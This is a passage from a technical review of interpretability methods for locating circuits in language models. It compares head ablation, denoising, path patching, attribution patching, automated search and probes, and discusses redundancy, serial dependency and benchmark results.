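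A smaller difference in loss between the blocks could mean that the model had become worse at copying or better at predicting the first block, so the study also checked the loss on each block. In GPT-2 small, removing the community barely changed the loss on the first block, from 12.61 to 12.41, but raised the loss on the copy from 0.21 to 11.76. Loss on ordinary text rose by 0.51 nats, so the damage was not confined to copying.

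Dividing the same community of heads differently can reverse how the parts compare with the whole, as the next table shows for GPT-2 small. Each control has the same number of heads from each layer as the group listed beside it.

| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Gain destroyed | Random groups: median | Random groups: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
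| Previous Token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Other community heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| 4.11 and the other 24 | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Splitting the community into the five induction heads and the other 25 gives parts whose ablation effects sum to 133.7%, well over the effect of ablating the whole community. Splitting the 25 further, into head 4.11 and the remaining 24, lowers the sum to 76.2%, well under that effect.

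The difference comes from head 4.11 and the other 24 heads. Removing them separately destroys 1.9% and 13.5% of the gain, but removing them together destroys 72.9%, an interaction of +57.5 percentage points. This is probably because some of the 24 can replace 4.11 in giving the induction heads information about the previous token. The interaction between these 25 heads and the five induction heads is −39.0 points, as expected if the induction heads depend on that information. One community can therefore contain both substitution and dependence between heads, and a single ratio for the whole group would hide this.

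The 13.5% effect of ablating the 24 heads is weak evidence by itself, because ablating one of the five random groups destroyed 36.1%. The 72.9% effect of ablating the 25 heads is much stronger evidence, because ablating a matched random group never destroyed more than 3.5%.

### Different groups with similar effects

Two methods of choosing heads can select almost entirely different groups that cause similar damage when ablated. Jiang and Zhang (2026) found this in Mamba-2 in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*. Unlike a transformer, Mamba-2 carries a running state from token to token, and a gate controls how strongly each token updates that state. A head in Mamba-2 is a set of channels that share one gate. It has no attention weights, but researchers can ablate its output as they would an attention head's.

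In the version with 2.7 billion parameters, Jiang and Zhang selected 254 "specialist" heads, whose gates respond to the token that marks the beginning of a text but not to other boundary tokens such as newlines. They then listed the 254 heads with the highest activations. Only 13 heads were in both groups.

The table shows how much zeroing each group's output raised the loss, in nats, compared with random groups of the same size. The prediction targets were newlines and the first eight tokens of a text.

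| Heads ablated | Number of heads | First eight tokens | Newlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 254 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| Highest activations | 254 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| In both lists | 13 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists only | 241 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Highest activations only | 241 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The 13 shared heads have an effect far out of proportion to their number. Without them, the highest-activation list has no clear effect on the first eight tokens. But both lists still have an effect on newlines without the shared heads, so shared members do not fully explain the similarity.

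The similarity also depends on the model. In a version with 1.3 billion parameters, removing the specialists raised the loss on the first eight tokens by 0.81 nats, while removing the heads with the highest activations raised it by 3.22.

In the larger model, Jiang and Zhang also ablated the specialists together with 1,810 "dual" heads, whose gates respond to two kinds of boundary token. The two groups share no heads. These figures are increases over the intact model's loss.

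| Target | Specialists | Dual heads | Sum | Both groups | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newlines | 7.50 | −0.87 | 6.63 | 9.36 | +2.73 |
| First eight tokens | 2.06 | 2.75 | 4.81 | 4.16 | −0.65 |

The effects are super-additive on newlines and sub-additive on the first eight tokens, so how the two groups' effects combine depends on which tokens are measured. Jiang and Zhang take the larger joint loss on newlines as evidence that the groups are not redundant, but backup would also produce a positive interaction. Removing the dual heads from the intact model improves newline prediction, but removing them once the specialists are gone worsens it by 1.86 nats. Neither explanation is secure, because the joint results have no confidence intervals and the dual heads make up 35% of the model's heads.

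### What "the circuit" can mean

Jiang and Zhang conclude that choosing heads by one measure can find a circuit but not necessarily the only one. Their ablations show that neither list contains all the important heads, but leave open whether the model has two alternative circuits or one larger circuit that includes both lists. In the name task, for example, the Induction heads and S-Inhibition heads belong to the same circuit, even though the two groups share no members and ablating either causes a large drop.

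Stronger evidence for alternative circuits comes from keeping each set of components and removing everything else. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports two subnetworks that each complete the name task with perfect accuracy but share only 4.1% of their combined parts. It questions the common assumption that a model carries out each behaviour through a unique or nearly unique mechanism. Tests that reward the smallest accurate circuit rest on the same assumption.

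These results show that a circuit can perform a task alone without being the only one that can, though they do not show that the two subnetworks contribute equally in the intact model. A claim to have found "the circuit" is therefore incomplete unless the researcher also says how they chose the components, what they replaced the others with, and whether they tested for components that the task needs or components that can perform it alone.

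Different selection methods can find different circuits for the same model and task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two methods that estimate the importance of heads and MLPs from gradients or similar signals. They measured overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.23 between circuits that the two methods found for the same task, compared with 0.56 between circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks.

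### Heads that many tasks share

Li and Subramani studied five models on six tasks, including the name task, addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. The components selected on at least half the prompts formed the circuit. They then zeroed each circuit on 200 other prompts and compared the effect with that of zeroing random components, matched in number and type.

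For most tasks, removing the circuits that overlapped most across tasks did much more damage than removing the random components. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. Replacing the components' outputs with their means instead of zero gave a similar gap of 1.6 points. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were far more task-specific, with a gap of 29.4 points under zero ablation.

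In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits contained the same 17 components (14 MLPs and three heads). Li and Subramani measured where the three heads attended from the last token of the prompt.

- Head 4.10 put 76% of its attention on the token that marks the beginning of the text and about 10% on the body of the prompt. Researchers call a head like this an attention sink.
- Head 15.18 put 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt. It attended to the names in the name task and to the digits in addition.
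- Head 9.21 divided its attention between the beginning-of-text token and the body of the prompt. In multiple-choice questions, it attended to the answer labels more than most heads did.

Head 15.18 seems to find relevant tokens in many kinds of prompt, so removing it could affect several tasks without showing how those tasks differ. The role of head 4.10 is less clear. Because attention weights must add up to one, a head with no useful token to attend to may put most of its weight on the first token. Li and Subramani measured attention only from the last token, and head 4.10 may be more useful at earlier positions.

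General-purpose heads appear in ablation results because a drop measures how much a task needs a head, not how few other tasks need it.

Random controls do not solve this problem. They usually exclude the circuit's own members, so they rarely contain the components that every task needs. Ablating a group with many general-purpose components will do more damage than ablating a random group, whatever the task.

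A better test separates the components that two circuits share from those that belong to only one, and ablates each set on several tasks. Li and Subramani did this with components selected on every prompt. For five of the six tasks, removing the shared components did the most damage, and removing the components in only one task's circuit generally damaged other tasks at least as much as that task. The exception was addition, where removing the components found only in its circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy, compared with an average of 25% on the other tasks.

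## How ablation compares with other ways of locating a circuit

Ablating heads one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each head, and the resulting drop in performance reflects both what the head does and how later components respond. Other methods need less computation or separate these effects, but most have trouble with either serial dependency or redundancy.

### Direct logit attribution

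Direct logit attribution calculates the term that each component adds to the logit difference. For head h,

contribution(h) = w · output(h) / s

where w is again the difference between the two names' directions in the last matrix, and s is the divisor from the intact run. A single forward pass gives the contribution of every head, and the contributions always add.

Researchers can do part of this calculation from the weights alone. *Successor Heads* passes a word such as "Monday" through the first MLP, one head's value and output matrices, and the model's last matrix. The head succeeds if "Tuesday" then scores higher than every other day. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 succeeded eight times as often as the next-best head.

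The researchers then ablated head 12.0 on 128 random passages. They took the tokens where this raised the model's loss and grouped them by what the head appeared to be doing. The table gives the share of the added loss that came from tokens where the head appeared to be continuing a series.

| Effect removed | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
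| Total | 27% | 30% |

*Successor Heads* concludes from these 2023 figures that later components matter little for this behaviour. The percentages are shares of three different totals, so they cannot be added together, and they do not give the size of the direct and indirect effects. They do show that continuing a series accounts for much more of the head's direct effect than of its indirect effect, so direct attribution works well for this head. On 64 prompts containing numbered lists, removing the head's direct contribution always lowered the correct token's logit more than removing any other head's did.

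Direct attribution works poorly for the early heads of the name circuit. Ablating induction head 5.5 causes the second-largest drop, but the head's direct contribution is zero because it does not write at the last token. When heads depend on one another in series, direct attribution assigns the credit to the head that writes the answer and little or none to the heads it relies on.

Direct attribution handles redundancy better than ablation, but only for heads that are already active. It assigns the Name Movers a large contribution, even though later components would compensate for most of the effect of ablating them. A backup head that writes nothing until the main heads are ablated gets a contribution of zero.

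### Noising and denoising

Noising is another name for resample ablation. Denoising is the reverse, in which researchers run the model on the other, corrupted prompt and restore one head's output from the original prompt.

Suppose a step has two inputs, A and B, and the corrupted prompt supplies neither. The step scores 1 when it works and 0 when it fails.

| Step | Both inputs intact | Only one intact | Neither intact | Noising effect of one input | Denoising effect of one input |
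|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both experiments produce a model with one intact input, but they compare it with different baselines. Noising compares it with the intact model, so it detects both inputs of the AND and neither input of the OR. Denoising compares it with the fully corrupted model, so it detects both inputs of the OR and neither input of the AND. In general,

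noising effect of A = denoising effect of A − I(A,B)

and the two experiments agree only when the interaction is zero.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this difference to classify connections. They added a third type, the ADDER, in which each input contributes separately, so both experiments detect it. They built one circuit by noising and another of the same size by denoising. They classified connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as ADDER.

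To test the labels on the name task, they removed one or two connections into the same component of GPT-2 small and measured the KL divergence. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection did little, but that is weak evidence for the label, because noising had already failed to detect those connections. The AND connections usually came from heads with different functions, while the OR connections came almost entirely from heads with the same function.

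Chen and colleagues also built circuits using both experiments. Removing one of these combined circuits from the model damaged performance more than removing a noising circuit of the same size, as expected if noising misses backups. But the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the noising circuits did, since a circuit can be faithful without its backups.

The labels depend on the two circuits being similar in size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include weak ADDER connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the method will mislabel them AND. Three labels also cannot describe every relation. For instance, a Negative Name Mover does more harm when the S-Inhibition heads are working, but it is not a second input needed for the right answer.

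### Two rankings of the same heads

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how far the choice of experiment changes the ranking of heads in trained models. They define the two estimates as follows:

natural indirect effect = score on the original prompt − score after corrupting the head

pure indirect effect = score after restoring the head − score on the corrupted prompt

The natural indirect effect comes from noising and the pure indirect effect from denoising. The rank correlation between them was as high as 0.996 on the singular-or-plural task in GPT-2 small, but it was 0.603 on a test of gender bias and 0.513 on the year-completion task. In GPT-2 XL, it fell to 0.10 on year completion, so the two experiments can produce very different rankings.

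On the name task, each list misses a recognisable group of heads. The four backup heads that behave most like Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising but between 15th and 128th by noising. Name Mover 9.9 ranks first by denoising and twelfth by noising. Noising ranks these heads lower because other components partly compensate for their loss.

Denoising misses nearly all of the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine Previous Token, Duplicate Token and Induction heads rank in the top 26 by noising effect, but only head 5.5 does by denoising effect, at 19th with an effect of 0.02. The S-Inhibition heads have small denoising effects too, from −0.02 to +0.25, because the corrupted sentence contains no "Mary" to copy.

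Running both experiments takes twice as much compute as running one. Together they measure each head's interaction with the rest of the model, but they do not identify which other heads are responsible.

### Path patching

Ablation changes everything a head sends to later components. Path patching changes only what it sends along a chosen route. To test whether head A affects head B directly, a researcher takes these steps:

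1. Run the model on the original and the corrupted prompt and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with A's output from the corrupted prompt, while holding all other heads at their original outputs, and record the input that now reaches B.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give B that altered input, let all later components respond, and measure the score.

The researcher can alter head B's queries, keys or values separately, which shows whether head A affects where B attends or what it copies. In the version Wang and colleagues used, the MLPs between A and B recompute their outputs, so a "direct" route from A to B may still pass through MLPs.

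Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the name circuit backwards. They started with the logits as the receiver and found the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers. Next they altered the Name Movers' queries and found that the S-Inhibition heads had the largest effect on those queries. Tracing the S-Inhibition heads' values led them to the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, and tracing the Induction heads' keys led them to the Previous Token heads.

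Ordinary ablation cannot reveal this order. Ablating head 5.5 or head 8.6 causes a large drop, and ablating both shows that their effects overlap, but neither result shows which head feeds the other. Path patching does, if the researcher tests the right receiver. The computation required grows with the number of receivers tested.

Path patching holds the other heads fixed, which also stops backup heads from responding. The Name Movers therefore show a large effect on the logits, whereas ordinary ablation makes their effect look small. But because the backups stay idle, path patching misses them unless the researcher ablates the main heads first, as in conditional co-ablation.

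Holding all attention weights fixed, as in a pattern-preserving ablation, is a coarser way to restrict the route. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that patching a whole hidden state kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights could not change. So most of that effect did not depend on redirecting attention, unlike the effect of an S-Inhibition head.

### Gradient estimates

GPT-2 small has so few heads that a researcher can measure each one's effect exactly by ablating it. This becomes impractical for larger models and for smaller components such as neurons. On a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, one for each neuron at each position.

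Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated change in score = (replacement output − original output) · gradient

The gradient measures how fast the score changes as the head's output moves away from its original value. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that two forward passes supply the outputs and one backward pass supplies the gradients for every component at once. The method assumes that the score changes at the same rate all the way to the replacement value.

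That assumption fails badly when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all of it is already on one token. Suppose a head attends to two tokens, and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's. The first token's attention weight is then 0.998, and the curve of weight against score difference is almost flat. If corrupting the prompt lowers the difference by 8, to −2, the weight falls to 0.119, a change of −0.878. The gradient at the starting point predicts a change of only −0.020, about 1/44 of the actual change.

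Kramár and colleagues fix this for queries and keys by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what follows. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

Their other fix addresses cancellation. Suppose a head's direct effect is 2.0 and its indirect effect is −1.8, for a total of 0.2. If the indirect effect is estimated as −1.98, an error of 10%, the estimated total falls to 0.02 and the head drops far down the ranking. Self-repair can create this pattern. The fix blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, which disrupts the cancellation, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. It needs one backward pass for each layer. They call the method with both fixes AtP* and recommend using its estimates only to decide which components to test first with exact patching.

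Another remedy is to measure the gradient at a different point. In the saturation example, the gradient halfway between the two scores predicts a change of −0.840, close to the true −0.878. *Whose Effect Is It?* also finds that gradients at the midpoint give estimates close to the true effect at the position where it measures the output. Integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between the two prompts.

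Researchers often apply these estimates to edges, the connections between components. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input. EAP-IG adds integrated gradients. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their library. The library also includes a variant that chooses a different path to avoid saturated regions and takes about twice as much computation.

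Li and Subramani describe relevance patching, which instead changes the rules for calculating the gradient by treating attention weights and normalisation divisors as constants. This avoids the flat part of the attention curve but removes any influence that passes through queries and keys, so it should undervalue heads that work by redirecting attention.

### Errors that start further downstream

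Correcting the component under test is often not enough. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to bending in the rest of the network. If δ is the change in a component's output and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score, then

true change = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

Attribution patching keeps only the first term of the Taylor expansion of a patch's effect. Zhang and Wang calculate the second term with one extra backward pass, and treat a large second term, relative to the first, as a warning that the estimate may be unreliable. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated.

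On the name task in GPT-2 small, the correction reduced the average error for the five most important components from 18.1% to 12.0% of the range of true effects. Dividing the change into five steps and correcting each one reduced it to 3.0%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%.

Such errors can affect a circuit. For example, head 4.11 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. This Previous Token head acts through the keys of later Induction heads, so its influence has to pass through their attention curves.

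Even a perfect estimate for each head would leave out interactions between heads. Zhang and Wang note that patching two heads together adds terms that combine the changes in both, and that the number of passes needed to calculate these terms for every pair grows with the square of the number of heads.

For the AND formula, K × a × b, the gradient with respect to either input is K when both inputs are 1, so attribution patching detects both. For the OR formula, K × [a + (1 − a) × b], both gradients are zero at the same input values, so attribution patching misses both inputs, as single-head ablation does.

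Integrated gradients can avoid giving zero for the OR if the researcher changes the whole prompt gradually. Suppose a and b rise together from 0 to 1. The average gradient for each input is K/2 in both the AND and the OR. The method finds all four inputs and splits the credit evenly, as the Shapley value would, but it does not distinguish the AND from the OR. Gradually changing only one head's output, with the rest of the model intact, would still give zero for the OR.

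### Results on benchmarks

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared these methods on four tasks and four language models. Each method ranks a model's connections. The benchmark then builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking, ablates everything outside each one by substituting outputs from matched prompts, and measures how far the circuit's faithfulness is from 1. The first two columns below show this distance averaged over all sizes, so lower is better. The last column shows the AUC for picking out the true connections in a model trained to contain a known circuit, so higher is better.

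| Method | Name task, GPT-2 small | Name task, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

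EAP-IG with varying inputs, run with five steps, did best on average across the benchmark. Varying the activations instead multiplies the number of passes by the number of layers.

Exact patching did worse than its approximations on two of these three tests. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow, which may explain part of the result. They also note that exact patching tests each edge separately, while the benchmark ablates many edges together. Integrated gradients splits credit evenly between redundant inputs, which may help here, although EAP does not do this and still beat exact patching on both tests.

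Whole components scored poorly partly because the benchmark measures a circuit's size by its connections. Including one head counts as including all of its outgoing connections, so a circuit made of heads reaches the size limit quickly. The low scores do not mean that heads are the wrong unit for explaining a behaviour.

In a later competition on the same benchmark, three teams submitted eight methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from averaging the scores of several methods and from discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of prompts. The second approach scored 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small and 0.01 in Qwen, so the best methods are hard to tell apart on this task. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG with varying inputs. *Circuit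 Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

A method with good average scores can still fail on small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, an automated search method, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits kept only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits with the same number of edges kept 79–99%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to be similarly faithful.

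On known circuits, these methods err mostly by leaving out real connections. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) attributes 72% of EAP's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's to missed edges. Missing redundant edges would produce this pattern, but we cannot tell from the totals how many of the missed edges were redundant.

### Automated search and learned masks

Ranking treats components separately. Search methods choose a whole set and test it together, so they can respond to what they have already removed.

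ACDC starts with the complete network and considers one connection at a time, removing it if the score stays within a chosen tolerance of the full model's. If a step needs both of its inputs (an AND), removing either one breaks the step, so ACDC keeps both. If either input is enough (an OR), ACDC removes the first one it considers and keeps the second, which is now essential. Which input it keeps therefore depends on the order in which it considers them.

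Learned masks give a similar result. The researcher trains gates as in Voita and colleagues' experiment, but with one gate for each connection. The training aims to preserve the model's predictions while keeping few gates open. For example, the penalty might be 1 for losing a step and 0.1 for each open connection.

| Connections kept | Total cost for an AND | Total cost for an OR |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.2 | 0.2 |
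| One | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The mask with the lowest loss keeps both inputs of the AND but only one input of the OR. The starting values of the mask's gates can determine which one it keeps. Optimizing a mask over many connections at once therefore does not solve the problem of redundancy, because the penalty on size favors removing spare parts.

Chen and colleagues found signs of this arbitrariness when they built 30 circuits from different random seeds. On the name task, with 1,000 connections per circuit, they compared circuits found by noising with circuits found by combining noising and denoising. With ACDC, two noising circuits differed from each other by about 22 more connections than two combined circuits did. With a learned mask, the gap was about 90. With EAP, it was only about 5, as expected if EAP consistently misses both redundant inputs. Denoising has the reverse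 problem, because the search then keeps both inputs of an OR and drops one input of an AND.

Choosing the whole set together can still improve the result. *IBCircuit* (2026) takes this approach. It recovered the accepted name circuit better than the methods it was compared with, though ACDC did better on the year-completion task. These results don't show that the method finds every backup, because the accepted circuit was found using particular ablations.

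### Attention patterns and probes

Researchers can also examine a head without changing anything. One forward pass gives the attention weights of every head, and these weights often suggest what a head does, such as finding a repeated name, but they do not show whether the model uses that head's output.

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. The version studied has 18 layers, each with three heads that move information between columns. Its task was to predict a × b + c from three input columns, a, b and c.

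The entropy of a head's attention measures how focused the head is, from 0 when all attention is on one place to 1 when it is spread evenly. In the first layer, heads 0 and 2 were about equally focused, with entropies of 0.22. Ablating head 0 there had almost no effect, but ablating head 2 changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, about five times the largest effect of ablating head 0 or head 1 in any layer.

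A head can therefore have focused attention without being necessary. Gupta and colleagues removed only one head at a time, so head 0 may still do useful work that another component can replace. Entropy measures only how concentrated the attention is, so two heads with the same entropy may attend to different columns.

The restoration experiments ranked the heads differently. Restoring head 2 in a corrupted run helped most in layer 6, not in the first layer, and the best results for the three heads were similar, from 0.196 to 0.228 standard deviations. A researcher who used only restoration would have missed how much more the intact model depends on head 2 than on the other two.

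A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the prompt from a head's output. If it succeeds, the output contains information about that property. In a chain of heads that pass on the same signal, a probe may succeed on every head, so it does not show where the model computes the signal. A probe may also succeed equally well on two redundant heads, or on a head whose output no later component uses.

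### Moving a head's output to another prompt

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asked how much we can conclude about a head that passes several of these tests at once. The experiments tested Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five kinds of problem, including arithmetic, dates and clock times.

Quirke began by zeroing heads to find those that mattered more for one kind of problem than for the others. Probes on the selected heads could then identify the kind of problem with 76–93% accuracy. Next, Quirke ablated heads and restored their original outputs in the same prompt to see whether this repaired the damage. Finally, Quirke moved a head's output into a prompt for a different operation. If the head carries the operation "add", its output should make the model give the sum in response to a subtraction prompt.

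In Qwen, zeroing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 for clock-time problems and by at most 0.486 for other problems. Restoring the output of head 0.0, the most important of the five, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that the head matters to the calculation.

Moving the head's output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the sum by 1.209. In the control, moving the head's output from another subtraction prompt raised it by more, 1.338. The head seems to carry general information about the prompt, which did not specifically make the model add.

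Quirke reports eight examples of heads or groups of heads that repaired at least 70% of the damage when restored. None transferred the operation cleanly. Some had almost no effect in the new prompt, and others had no more effect than the controls.

One explanation is serial dependency. If the model needs several heads to select an operation, moving one of them leaves the others indicating subtraction, and the test fails for the same reason that denoising misses one input of an AND. Moving groups of five heads also failed in two of the examples, but a larger group or the MLPs might carry the missing part.

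Quirke does not conclude that the models lack a transferable state. Only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem received the full test. In one check, a vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt did not specify the task, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The method can therefore detect a transferable state in some conditions, but may miss one that has to override an instruction.

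The table compares the methods for two heads, A and B. It lists the compute each method uses on one prompt, or on a pair of prompts if the method needs two.

| Method | What it estimates | Cost | If a step needs both heads | If either head is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-head ablation (noising) | Total effect of losing a head | One run per head | Finds both | Misses both |
| Direct logit attribution | What a head writes to the score | One run for all heads | Credits the head that writes the answer | Finds active heads, misses idle backups |
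| Denoising | Effect of restoring a head | One run per head | Misses both | Finds both |
| Path patching | Effect along a chosen route | A few runs per head and receiver | Shows which head feeds which | Finds active heads, misses idle backups |
| Attribution patching | First-order estimate of ablation | Two forward passes and one backward pass | Finds both, unless saturation hides them | Misses both |
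| Integrated gradients over inputs | Average sensitivity between prompts | About five times as many passes | Finds both | Finds both, but cannot tell OR from AND |
| Greedy search by noising | A small set that preserves the score | At least one run per connection | Keeps both | Keeps one |
| Learned mask by noising | A small set that preserves the score | A training run | Keeps both | Keeps one |
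| Attention patterns and probes | Where a head attends or what its output encodes | One run, plus training for a probe | Cannot show the dependency | Cannot show that one replaces the other |
| Cross-prompt transfer | Whether a head's output carries a computation | One run per head, plus controls | May fail for either head alone | May succeed with one head |
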